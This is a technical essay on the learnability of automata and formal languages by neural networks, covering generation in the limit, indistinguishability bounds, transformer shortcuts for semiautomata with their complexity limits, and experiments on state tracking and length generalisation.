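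The study's definition of learning requires one algorithm to succeed on every automaton in the class and with every distribution of inputs, so a single family of hard cases is enough to rule out such an algorithm. Other automata may still be easy to learn. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* gives efficient algorithms for automata whose states are connected arbitrarily but have typical, randomly chosen labels. These algorithms only observe the machine's output on random input. Gradient training also succeeds on many small automata. Kearns and Valiant note that an algorithm by Angluin learns finite automata efficiently when the learner can choose its own test strings.

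The lower bounds by Sharan and colleagues are stronger in one respect, because they apply to a randomly chosen machine from the hard family. But they don't imply that text, or any other natural data, resembles that family. Showing that a particular data set is hard to predict would require an argument about its own distribution.

Conversely, a low loss on data from a hard family does not show that the model has solved the hard problem. If a single XOR bit follows 100 random bits, a model that ignores the XOR comes within 0.0075 bits of the best possible average loss per bit. The instance might also be easy. A learner can find a hidden subset of two bits by trying all 4,950 pairs. Measuring the loss on the XOR bit alone is a better test, since guessing gives 1 bit and knowing the subset gives 0.24. Even a good result there would show only that the model can solve this instance.

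### Generating valid strings without identifying the language

Another line of theory uses no probabilities and only requires the learner to produce valid new examples. Gold introduced the basic setting in 1967. An adversary picks a language, here meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

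Gold proved that this is impossible for many lists, including the list of all languages that finite automata can recognise. In 1980, Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it, and they are very restricted. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the difficulty using integers instead of strings. The candidates are all arithmetic progressions, some with a first number and some continuing forever in both directions.

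The adversary starts listing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the learner never guesses "all numbers from 0 upwards", the adversary keeps going, and the learner fails on that language. If it does, the adversary lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all numbers from −1 upwards", then lists −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the list contains every integer, so the true language is the set of all integers, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

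Producing new members is easier. A learner given 5 and 12 can infer that the step of the progression divides 7, so 19, 26, 33 and every later number in that sequence must belong to the language. The learner can go on producing valid numbers forever without determining the true step or whether the progression has a first number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in this sense is possible for every countable list of languages. Their method uses two steps:

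1. At each stage, the learner discards the languages that lack some string it has seen. It calls a remaining language critical if every earlier remaining language on the list contains it. The critical languages are therefore nested, each inside the one before.
2. At stage t, the learner takes the last critical language among the first t on the list and outputs an unseen string from it.

The first step never eliminates the true language. Any language earlier on the list that does not contain the true language lacks at least one of its strings, and the adversary eventually reveals such a string. Once this has happened for every such language, the true language is always critical. When t has also passed the true language's position on the list, the learner always chooses either the true language or a subset of it, so every output is valid, although the learner never finds out when this point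 has arrived.

A later paper, *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit (2026)*, covers collections of any size, including uncountable ones. It shows that if generation is possible, a generator can do it using only the set of strings seen so far, regardless of their order or repetition.

*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a generator that remembers only the current example can succeed on any countable list of languages, provided that each example appears only finitely often and the generator outputs an infinite set of strings instead of a single one. Given string x, the generator looks at the first n languages, keeps those that contain x, and outputs the strings they all share. The strings are numbered, and the generator chooses the largest n, up to x's number, for which this shared set is infinite. For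 all but finitely many examples, the first n languages include the true one, so the output lies entirely inside it.

However, this generator may cover only a small part of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple (2026)* notes that generation in the limit rules out invalid output in the long run but not mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of valid outputs. The result therefore does not carry over directly to cross-entropy, where a low loss requires coverage as well as validity. A model's loss is infinite if it assigns zero probability to a valid string that occurs in the data.

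Kleinberg and colleagues calculate how much of the true language a generator with limited memory can guarantee to cover. With five candidate languages and no memory, a generator can output sets that cover one sixth of the true language infinitely often, and no higher fraction can be guaranteed for every list of five languages. Remembering the last hundred examples, or any other fixed number, does not raise this fraction. Storing one example that the generator chooses raises it to one third, and storing three raises it to the whole language.

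The window fails here because the adversary can put long stretches of uninformative examples between the informative ones. Long gaps don't cause this failure in the theorem by Sharan and colleagues, because the loss is an average and rare dependencies contribute little to it. How useful a short memory is therefore depends heavily on how one scores the predictions.

### Output that small tests cannot tell from the data

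Next-token training does guarantee something about longer stretches of text. Cao and Vempala define a distinguisher as a test that takes the beginning of a document and k tokens that follow it, and outputs yes or no. For example, a test might check whether the next ten tokens contain an arithmetic error. The k tokens come either from the real document or from the model. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes in the two cases, averaged over positions in real documents.

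If the excess loss is small enough, every such test has a small advantage, however much computing power it uses. For stretches of k tokens and an excess of e nats per token, the advantage is at most √(ke/2). For example, with ten-token stretches and an excess of 0.002 nats per token, it is at most 0.1. On real text, where the lowest achievable loss is unknown, the excess may be much larger.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem, which does not require knowing the excess, applies to recurrent networks that reach the lowest possible next-token loss for their size. They prove that, for suitable model sizes, no test that a sufficiently small recurrent network can carry out has an advantage above a chosen limit ε. The model's size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the test, and does not depend on the document's length.

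The proof shows how to use any successful test to improve the model. Suppose a test detects some error in the model's output, so it tends to return yes there, and has an advantage of a. Giving less probability to continuations that trigger the test then lowers the next-token loss by at least a²/4k, and a slightly larger network can make this change. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by ε²/4k, no small test has an advantage above ε. This holds even if training never finds the test, as long as the loss has stopped falling.

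Such drops cannot continue forever. For binary text with k = 10 and ε = 0.1, each drop must be at least 0.00025 nats. A model that always answers one half has a loss of 0.693 nats, so there can be at most 2,772 drops. Cao and Vempala choose a model size at random from a range ten times as long. There is then at least a 90% chance that the next size up brings no such drop, in which case the smaller model passes every test.

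The theorem guarantees that if a small network can check the steps of a calculation, a model that meets the theorem's conditions will get nearly as many of them right as the training data do. But the conditions are strict. Training has to find the lowest loss for each network size, which gradient descent may not do, and the theorem does not establish how much data this would take. The resulting network may also need exponentially many steps to produce its output. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some data, such as the texts about prime factors, where a small test can check an answer that no efficient model is likely to find.

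Even when all the conditions hold, a model can pass these tests without recovering the process. The advantage is an average, so a rule that affects fewer than one in ten stretches of text can never give a test an advantage above 0.1. A model could break that rule every time and still pass. The tests also use only openings from real documents, so they don't show what the model does after an opening that never occurs, such as abaa. No test of the output could show whether a model had recovered the machine with states L and R or its equivalent with states L′ and R′.

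Pseudorandom data are the extreme case. Suppose each training document is the output of a pseudorandom generator with a fresh seed, and a model gives every bit a probability of one half. No efficient test can distinguish the model's output from the training data with more than a negligible advantage. Yet the model's excess loss is almost 1 bit per symbol, and the model contains no part of the generator.

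## How can a transformer reproduce an automaton without running it step by step?

A predictor that ignores a rare rule has a small excess loss but still makes mistakes. A network can also give the right answer on every possible input using steps that the process never takes. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove that transformers can do this for any deterministic process with finitely many states, and work out how few layers it takes.

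A recurrent network can simulate an automaton directly, with one update per symbol. *Indexing* (2026) traces this observation to Minsky in 1967. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than symbols to read, so it cannot use a separate layer for each update.

### Semiautomata and shortcuts

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

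q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t).

One example is a light with a push button, whose states are off and on and whose symbols are "press" and "leave alone". A Rubik's Cube is a much larger one, with the turns of its faces as symbols. In a semiautomaton, unlike a hidden Markov model, the starting state and the input symbols determine every later state, so a perfect predictor of the states has zero loss.

To simulate a semiautomaton at length T, a network must take any sequence of T symbols and output the correct state after each one. With two possible symbols and T = 100, it must do this for about 1.27 × 10³⁰ sequences. A statistical shortcut that fails on unusual sequences does not meet this definition.

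A transformer with T layers could imitate a recurrent network on an input of length T by performing one update per layer, in order. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each T, in which the number of layers divided by T tends to zero as T grows. Each network may have its own weights.

This definition admits some uninteresting solutions. A very wide network of constant depth could store the answers for all |Σ|^T sequences in a table. A less wide network could process the input in chunks. For 10,000 binary symbols, each of 100 layers would perform 100 updates at once, but looking up the effect of 100 symbols would still take a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Liu and colleagues exclude such networks by requiring the width to grow at most polynomially with T and with the numbers of states and symbols. A network of that size is too small to store the table, so it must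 use some structure in the automaton.

### Parity by counting

In the input sequence, 1 means a press of the button and 0 means leaving it alone. If the light is off at the start, it is on whenever the number of presses so far is odd. Whether a number is odd or even is called its parity, and one transformer layer can compute the parity of the presses for the whole sequence.

Attention weights every symbol up to the current position equally, which gives their average. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the averages at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The average and the position together determine the number of presses so far, which is 1, 1, 2 and 3. The small feedforward network at each position then takes the remainder after division by two, which gives 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the light is on, on, off and on.

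The feedforward network computes the remainder, and this step takes the most resources. Each unit in the network outputs zero up to some threshold and a rising line beyond it. A weighted sum of these units can form a zigzag that equals 1 at odd counts and 0 at even ones. Each count needs its own bend in the line, so the number of units grows in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues point out that units with a periodic response, such as a sine, would remove this requirement. The network also needs enough numerical precision to distinguish 50/100 from 51/100, and the number of bits this takes grows with log T.

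In this solution, the network computes the light's state separately at each position instead of updating it after each press. It outputs the state at position 3, but at position 4 it counts all the presses again without using that output.

### Any automaton, by composing moves

Counting is enough for the light because the order of the presses does not matter, but in most automata it does. Suppose three cups stand at places 0, 1 and 2, with a ball under one of them. The symbol r moves each cup to the next place, and the cup at 2 to 0. The symbol s swaps the cups at 1 and 2. A ball that starts at 0 ends at 2 after r then s, but at 1 after s then r.

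Following the ball takes one update per symbol. Alternatively, we can describe each symbol by listing where it sends balls from 0, 1 and 2, so r is (1, 2, 0) and s is (0, 2, 1). We can combine two such lists into one. For r followed by r, a ball from 0 goes to 1 and then 2, a ball from 1 goes to 2 and then 0, and a ball from 2 goes to 0 and then 1, which gives (2, 0, 1).

For the eight symbols r r s r r s s r, neighbouring pairs can be combined at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and finally the two halves:

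| Round | What has been combined | Where balls from 0, 1 and 2 end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rr, sr, rs, sr | (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | rrsr, rssr | (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) |
| 3 | rrsrrssr | (1, 0, 2) |

A ball that starts at 0 therefore ends at 1. Following it one symbol at a time gives the places 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, which ends at the same place. The starting place is used only at the end, to look up the result in the final list.

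The method works for every semiautomaton, because each symbol is a function from states to states and functions can be composed in any grouping that keeps their order. This includes semiautomata with symbols that merge states, such as a "reset to 0" symbol, which would be the list (0, 0, 0).

The table gives only the final state, but a simulation needs the state after every symbol, so each position has its own list. In each round, attention fetches the list from an earlier position, and the feedforward network combines it with the current position's list. The earlier position is one place back in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. After these rounds, the list describes the last two, four and eight symbols up to that position, respectively. Near the beginning, missing symbols count as moves that leave the state unchanged.

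Each round doubles the stretch that a list covers, so T symbols need about log₂ T rounds. A hundred symbols need seven rounds, and a million need 20. For 100 symbols, the network does up to 700 compositions where a recurrent network does 100 updates, but the compositions within each round run in parallel. Liu and colleagues prove that the network can also stay small. The number of activations at each position grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the feedforward networks grows with the square of the number of states.

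### Constant depth from counters and memories

Seven layers for 100 symbols is a large reduction, but parity needed only one layer at any length. The cups example needs only two, because the transformer can track two quantities instead of the ball.

If the ball starts at 0, two sums give its position. The first counts the swaps up to each point, and only whether this count is even or odd matters. The second adds 1 for each r that comes after an even number of swaps and subtracts 1 for each r that comes after an odd number. The ball's position is the second sum modulo 3 if the number of swaps is now even, or the negative of that sum modulo 3 if it is odd.

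| Symbol | r | r | s | r | r | s | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps so far | even | even | odd | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Place of the ball | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule works because swapping places 1 and 2 is the same as changing the sign of the place modulo 3. One layer can compute the parity of the swaps at all positions at once. This gives the sign of each r, so a second layer can add up the signed r's the same way the first layer counted the swaps.

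The cups thus reduce to a counter modulo 2 that controls a counter modulo 3. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite semiautomaton breaks down into indivisible parts in a similar way, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. A large class of semiautomata, called solvable, can be built from only counters modulo a prime and resettable memories. The most recent "store" symbol in the input determines a memory's state, so a transformer can simulate a memory in one layer by putting all its attention weight on that symbol.

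The parts form a cascade: each receives the original input and the states of earlier parts, but nothing from later ones. A transformer can therefore compute all of one part's states before starting on the next part. The number of parts depends on the automaton, not on the length of the input, so a longer input does not require more layers.

A constant-depth network can still be large. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the depth is of order |Q|² log |Q|, and one term in the width is of order |Q| raised to a power that grows like 2^|Q|. Ignoring constant factors, the width bound for an automaton with ten states would have more than a thousand digits. These are worst-case figures, and a particular automaton can need far less, as the cups example shows. The theorem also proves only that a decomposition exists, not how to find it, so training would have to search for one.

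In this construction, the counters again use a zigzag that grows with T, and each length needs its own network. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves the stronger result that a single transformer can simulate a solvable automaton at every length. The proof assumes idealised attention, which averages equally over all positions tied for the highest score, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. A memory takes one layer and a counter modulo any prime takes eight, so a network that handles the cups at every length would need 16 layers, while one built for a single length needs two.

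### A walk between two walls

Some automata have much shallower shortcuts than the general theorem suggests. Suppose a walker moves left or right along a line of n places with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall has no effect. Liu and colleagues note that this is one of the extreme cases for Krohn–Rhodes theory, but they prove that two layers are enough, however long the line or the walk is.

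Without walls, the walker's position would be its starting position plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. Walls make this sum wrong because they block some of the moves. But if we know when the walker was last at a wall, and which wall it was, we can start the sum from there. The first layer computes the net count of moves at every point in the input sequence, and the second finds the most recent visit to a wall.

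Suppose a walker starts at place 1 on a line with places 0 to 3 and makes the moves R R R L R R L L. The running count of right moves minus left moves is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. Adding the final count to the starting place gives 3, which is wrong because the wall at 3 blocked two of the right moves.

Looking back from the end, we first find a highest and lowest count that differ by 3, the distance between the walls, when we reach the count of 1 after the first move. The highest count since then is 4, after the sixth move. Between those two moves the walker made a net three moves to the right, which would have taken it from place 0 exactly to the right-hand wall. A walker that began further right could not have finished further left, so wherever it was after the first move, it was at place 3 after the sixth. It has since moved left twice and is now at place 1.

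If the lowest count had come after the highest, the same reasoning would have put the walker at the left-hand wall. On a short walk, the counts may never spread that far. This case can be handled by adding three moves left to the start of the input, followed by enough moves right to reach the starting place.

The two-layer result assumes that the feedforward networks include an operation that picks the largest of several numbers. Without that operation, the construction needs either width exponential in n or depth that grows with log n. In both cases, the depth does not depend on the length of the walk.

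### Where constant depth stops

The general method with log T rounds works for all semiautomata, but the constant-depth construction works only for solvable ones. Whether a semiautomaton is solvable depends on the reversible shuffles that sequences of symbols can perform on its states. For two such shuffles a and b, performing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b changes nothing if the order of a and b doesn't matter. Otherwise, it leaves a shuffle called a commutator.

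With three cups, every commutator is a rotation, like r or rr. Rotations can be performed in any order, so the commutator of two rotations does nothing. A group of shuffles is solvable if repeatedly taking commutators in this way leaves only the shuffle that does nothing after a fixed number of rounds. A semiautomaton is solvable if all the groups of shuffles within it are. The group of all shuffles of three or four cups is solvable, but the group for five cups is not, because the commutators of its even shuffles (those made from an even number of swaps) generate all the even shuffles again.

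A non-solvable semiautomaton can have just five states, because tracking a single ball under five cups already involves the group of even shuffles of five objects. Liu and colleagues give the minimum as 60, one state for each of those shuffles, which is too high. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares the parts of an automaton to instructions in a computer program. An instruction such as x = 4 acts like a memory, and x = x + 5, with values that wrap around, acts like a counter. Instructions that swap the values of variables correspond to the harder kind of part, although swaps among fewer than five variables still reduce to counters.

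The limit for non-solvable semiautomata depends on two classes of problems from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a network of logic gates must be to solve a problem. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve in a constant number of layers, using gates that accept any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits can use a majority gate, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting possible, so parity is in TC0.
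- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a number of layers proportional to log T, with at most two inputs per gate.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains more, but nobody has proved it.

Barrington showed in 1986 that shuffling five cups is enough to evaluate any NC1 circuit. To compute the AND of two bits, x and y, we perform a shuffle a if x is 1, perform a shuffle b if y is 1, then undo a if x is 1 and undo b if y is 1. These steps cancel unless both bits are 1, in which case they leave the commutator of a and b. With five cups, we can choose a and b so that the commutator is a shuffle of the same type, which can then serve as a in a larger AND. A fixed extra shuffle at the end handles NOT. Each level of the circuit makes the sequence about four times as long, so ten levels on 1,024 inputs take roughly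 a million shuffles. That is the square of the number of inputs, which is still polynomial. This nesting fails in a solvable group because the commutators do nothing after a fixed number of levels.

Suppose a transformer of constant depth and polynomial width, with numbers of about log T bits, could track the five cups through sequences of any length. A TC0 circuit can do everything that such a transformer does, so it could evaluate every NC1 circuit by tracking the cups, and the two classes would be the same. Liu and colleagues prove this lower bound: no such transformer can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton at large T unless TC0 = NC1. *Indexing* reports the same boundary for some state-space models, a family of simplified recurrent networks.

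No one has proved that the classes differ, even after a year in which AI systems settled many open problems in the field. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still assumes it, and no title in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of theoretical results that OpenAI released that autumn, concerns the question. The November proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not settle it either. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

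How much of TC0 a transformer can compute depends on its width and precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) shows that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially with the input and their precision grows logarithmically. With constant precision, the corresponding result covers only AC0, which lacks majority gates and does not contain parity. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) records a conjecture that transformers of constant width cannot compute some TC0 problems even with logarithmic precision. This limit apparently does not affect finite automata, because if TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised transformers in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* can simulate all solvable automata and no others.

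### Has an exact shortcut missed the mechanism?

An exact shortcut outputs the same states as the automaton on every sequence of the length it is built for. It computes them from counts of presses, signed totals, or lists of where each starting state would lead, rather than from the automaton's previous state. The network therefore does not meet the requirement that a model reach its output by the same steps as the process.

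One can see this as a real failure. The light's next state depends on whether it is currently on or off, so if someone turns it on by hand after the 50th symbol, every later state changes. In the parity network, the state after 50 symbols is only an output. Changing it doesn't affect positions 51 to 100, because the network counts the presses separately for each position. The network responds correctly to an extra press in the input, but it has no variable that one could set to represent turning on the light by hand.

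Liu and colleagues view shortcuts more favourably, calling them "perfectly valid ways to represent recurrent computations". The composed functions can reasonably be considered part of the automaton, since they are exactly what its symbols do to its states, and nothing in the rule δ makes one grouping of them more correct than another. Someone who knows that r r s r r s s r exchanges places 0 and 1 knows more about the cups than someone who followed one ball.

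The same sequences of inputs and states could also have come from a clerk, rather than a light, who counts votes and records after each one whether the total is odd. A network that counts would then match the clerk's method, while a recurrent network that flips one bit would not. Calling the shortcut a failure therefore requires knowing how the data were generated, which can't be determined from the sequences alone.

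A more practical objection is that a shortcut built for sequences of 100 symbols is not guaranteed to give the correct state after the 101st, whereas the rule δ determines the state after any number of symbols. Only some constructions have this limitation, because a single idealised transformer can handle every length.

The choice of intermediate quantity still affects what a network must get right. The light has only two states, and almost any training sequence includes both many times, but the count in a sequence of 100 symbols can take 101 values. If the symbols are fair coin flips, a count of 80 or more occurs about once in 1.8 billion sequences, so a network whose zigzag was wrong for those counts would have almost the same loss as one whose zigzag was correct for every count.

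## Does training find these shortcuts, and where do they fail?

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that the proofs that logarithmic depth is enough concern constructing a solution, not learning one. Liu and colleagues studied learning experimentally by training transformers on many automata and testing them first on sequences like those in training, then on unusual ones.

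### Nineteen automata

The 19 semiautomata included counters, walks between two walls, nested brackets and all the shuffles of five objects. For each one, the researchers drew random sequences of 100 symbols and trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to output the state after every symbol. A run used at most about 5 million of more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so no network could succeed by memorising sequences. They repeated the training 20 times for each combination of automaton and depth and tested the networks on 2,048 new sequences.

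For every automaton, the best network at some depth gave more than 99% of the states correctly. The typical network often did much worse:

| Automaton | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on nine places | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 12 | 100% | 86.4% |
| Counter modulo 4 | 13 | 100% | 64.9% |
| Shuffles of three cups | 2 | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Shuffles of three cups | 5 | 100% | 81.3% |
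| Shuffles of five objects | 7 | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Shuffles of five objects | 16 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Training was unstable. Two runs that differed only in their random seed could reach very different accuracies, and some networks lost accuracy as training continued. Many needed more layers than the theory requires. In theory, two layers are enough for the three cups, but none of the 20 two-layer networks got even a third of the states right. The success on five objects does not conflict with the lower bound for non-solvable automata, because that bound applies to networks whose depth stays fixed as sequences get longer.

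Liu and colleagues found a resemblance between networks trained on the walk and their two-layer construction. Some attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) averaged over all earlier moves, and others concentrated on the most recent visit to a wall. But they could interpret only a few simple models, and they do not claim that the trained networks match their constructions.

### Rare counts and longer sequences

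A perfect score on 2,048 random sequences is weak evidence of accuracy on inputs that random sampling rarely produces. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the parity of 40 random bits, with ones and zeros equally likely, then tested them on the same automaton with the share of ones varied from 5% to 95%. The transformer's accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half, while an LSTM's stayed perfect.

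Their explanation is that the transformer counts the ones and has to learn from examples whether each count is odd. After 40 fair coin flips, the count is usually close to 20. It reaches 30 in about one sequence in 900, and 36 in about one in 11 million, so errors on such counts barely affect the training loss. But when nine symbols in ten are ones, the average final count is 36, and the network must answer for counts that may never have appeared in training.

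Accuracy also fell as the number of ones in a test sequence moved away from its usual value, which further supports this explanation. Low counts caused more trouble than high ones, even though every sequence passes through low counts near its start. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned counts together with positions. Five ones are the most likely result after ten symbols, but exactly five after 40 symbols occur only about once in 1.7 million sequences. When the researchers randomly shifted the position numbers during training, accuracy at low counts improved considerably. This evidence is indirect, since they did not trace the computation inside these networks.

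Longer sequences bring both new counts and new positions. Transformers trained on sequences of 40 symbols lost accuracy sharply on sequences of up to 128, for both parity and nested brackets. Shifting the positions during training or removing the position information helped, but neither eliminated their errors. The LSTM again made no errors.

In this way, a computational shortcut can become a statistical one. A network that has learned the right answers only for common counts depends on about half the training symbols being 1s. It would have no rare counts to learn if it instead flipped a single bit each time it read a 1.

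No simple rule yet predicts which automata cause this trouble. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares recognising strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa with the very similar task of recognising strings made from ab and aabb. Transformers handle longer strings much better in one task than in the other, and earlier theories of what transformers can express do not explain why.

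### Two ways of tracking a permutation

The parity experiments suggest one method, but training can also lead to different methods on the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of either three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects.

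Training produced two mechanisms. The first, which the study calls the associative algorithm, resembles the method of combining neighbouring moves, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The second starts with a simpler calculation, counting the odd permutations to find the parity of the result. For five objects, this reduces the 120 possible orders to 60. The network then finds the right one by a process resembling the associative algorithm.

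To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, at a single layer and for all positions up to a chosen point. If the original answer returned, the copied activations carried the information needed to produce it. In some networks, the number of positions that had to be copied grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the length of the blocks it combines. In others, copying the activations for part of the sequence at the middle layers restored everything about the answer except its parity.

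Linear probes divided the networks into the same two groups. The probes could decode the parity of the result from fairly early layers in the second group, but in the first group they could decode it only from the last layer or not at all. The researchers found no evidence that any network updated the order one permutation at a time. They caution that these signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so the exact mechanisms may be more complicated.

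Both kinds of network were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-based ones. In the parity-based networks, the predicted order became unreliable first, while its parity stayed correct on longer sequences. The associative networks also tended to learn faster and reach a somewhat lower loss, so the loss partly reflected the difference between the two kinds.

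The order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a network learned. Among models with the GPT-2 architecture, about half learned the associative algorithm and half the parity-based one. Models with the Pythia architecture tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-based one if they started from random weights.

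Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer which mechanism a network learned by training it on something else first. Some networks first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, in which each topic favoured certain permutations of three objects, and all of these went on to learn the associative algorithm. Training first on parity alone produced the parity-based mechanism, even in Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training first on documents made of uniformly random permutations had no effect. The final task was the same in every case, so earlier training had changed the network's inductive bias.

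### Recurrent networks and code

In these experiments, the networks received the correct state after every step, which ordinary text seldom provides. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the permutation task as Python sessions, in which commands rearrange the values of variables and an occasional print statement shows one of them. The model predicts the next token.

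They compared transformers with DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network. Such a network updates its memory by a linear function of the old memory, which lets training process many positions in parallel. Leaving out the term that writes new information, DeltaNet multiplies its memory by the matrix

I − βkkᵀ,

where the input determines the number β and the vector k, which has length 1. Suppose the memory holds two variables and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix swaps their values. With β = 1, it replaces both by their average, which destroys the information about which was which. The usual version of DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1. An extended version allows values up to 2.

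The researchers trained models of about 280 million parameters on sessions with up to 64 commands that could rearrange five variables in any way. Only the extended DeltaNet learned the task reliably, and in all five runs it also worked on longer sessions with fewer print statements. The usual DeltaNet and the transformer failed. Inside the extended network, one head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. Restricting β to smaller values in that head greatly reduced accuracy, while the same restriction on any other head made no difference. This identified the head as a component that the network uses to apply the rearrangements.

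Real programs are harder because some steps are hidden. For example, a command may swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. A perfect observer must then keep a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the program, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of each new observation. A linear update cannot do this division, so if each observation rules out half the remaining probability, the stored numbers halve each time. After 20 observations they are less than a millionth of their original size, and eventually they are too small for the computer to represent. Siems and colleagues show this for two natural ways of storing the beliefs, not for every possible linear network.

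A recurrent architecture does not guarantee good results on longer sequences either. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports an experiment with four levels of difficulty: variables that never change, receive new values, add to their own value, or swap values. The researchers trained models on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Recurrent networks related to DeltaNet stayed accurate at all lengths on the first three levels. On swaps, they were perfect within the training range but not beyond it. The version with the extended range of β performed well up to roughly ten times the training length, while the other began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

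The transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. On the easier levels, the best ones kept working up to about ten times the training length. Earlier theory implied that a network with β between 0 and 1 could not keep a repeating count, so it was surprising that these networks handled the variables that add to themselves. The study proves that rounding errors can make some such counts possible.

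### Logic problems and arithmetic

Researchers saw similar failures in reasoning tasks before most of this work on automata. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on logic problems. BERT was highly accurate on new problems generated the same way as its training problems but failed on problems generated differently, so it had not learned the correct reasoning function. The paper attributes this to BERT's reliance on statistical features, simple properties of a problem that happen to predict its answer.

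Such features arise from logic itself. Suppose a problem gives some facts and if–then rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the number of rules alone provides some information about the answer, which a model can use without applying any rule. According to the study, there are countless features of this kind, some very complicated, so it is hard to remove them all from the training data.

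*Faith and Fate* (2023) examined tasks with many intermediate results, such as multiplying multi-digit numbers. It drew each calculation as a graph, with every result linked to the earlier ones it depends on, and checked how often parts of that graph had appeared in the training data. Those parts had appeared much more often for problems the models solved than for problems they got wrong. The study concludes that the models may have been matching familiar pieces of calculation instead of applying a general method. However, this correlation could also arise if frequent examples of the steps helped the models learn a general method.

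Both studies show that models of that time could do well on-distribution without learning the intended procedure, but they don't establish the limits of 2026 systems. Since then, developers have trained models to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and researchers have learned more about how the form of training examples affects what a model learns.

### The path-star task

The path-star task shows how much the form of the examples can matter. Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced it in 2024 as evidence of a flaw in next-token training. Each graph has several arms that meet at a start node. The model receives all the graph's connections in random order, plus the start and end of one arm, and must write out that arm from start to end.

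*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example with 12 arms, in which the model must get from 29 to 2 and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The only hard step is the first, from 29 to 12, because the model has to find 12 by working backwards from 2 to 59, then 6, then 12.

In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier tokens while it predicts each new one. To predict 6, it can find the connection that starts with 12, and to predict 59, the one that starts with 6. The first and last nodes are already in the question. The model therefore needs to trace the arm for only one token in the answer, and in practice models learn the lookup but not the tracing. When they have to write the whole answer themselves, they choose an arm at random.

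This failure raises the loss, but averaging over tokens can make the increase look small. Guessing among 12 arms adds log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, to the loss on a single token. Averaged over the five tokens of the answer, that is 0.72 bits per token. If each arm had 100 nodes, the average would be only 0.036 bits per token, but the model would still choose the wrong arm 11 times out of 12.

Frydenlund confirmed that small transformers fail at this task even when the graph has only nine nodes, and found several minor changes that make it learnable. One is to hide some of the earlier answer tokens during training, which blocks the lookup. Another is to ask for a randomly chosen node on the arm instead of always its last one. The model then needs to trace only one connection back to 12 if the chosen node is 6, and two if it is 59. Training on graphs of different sizes also helps.

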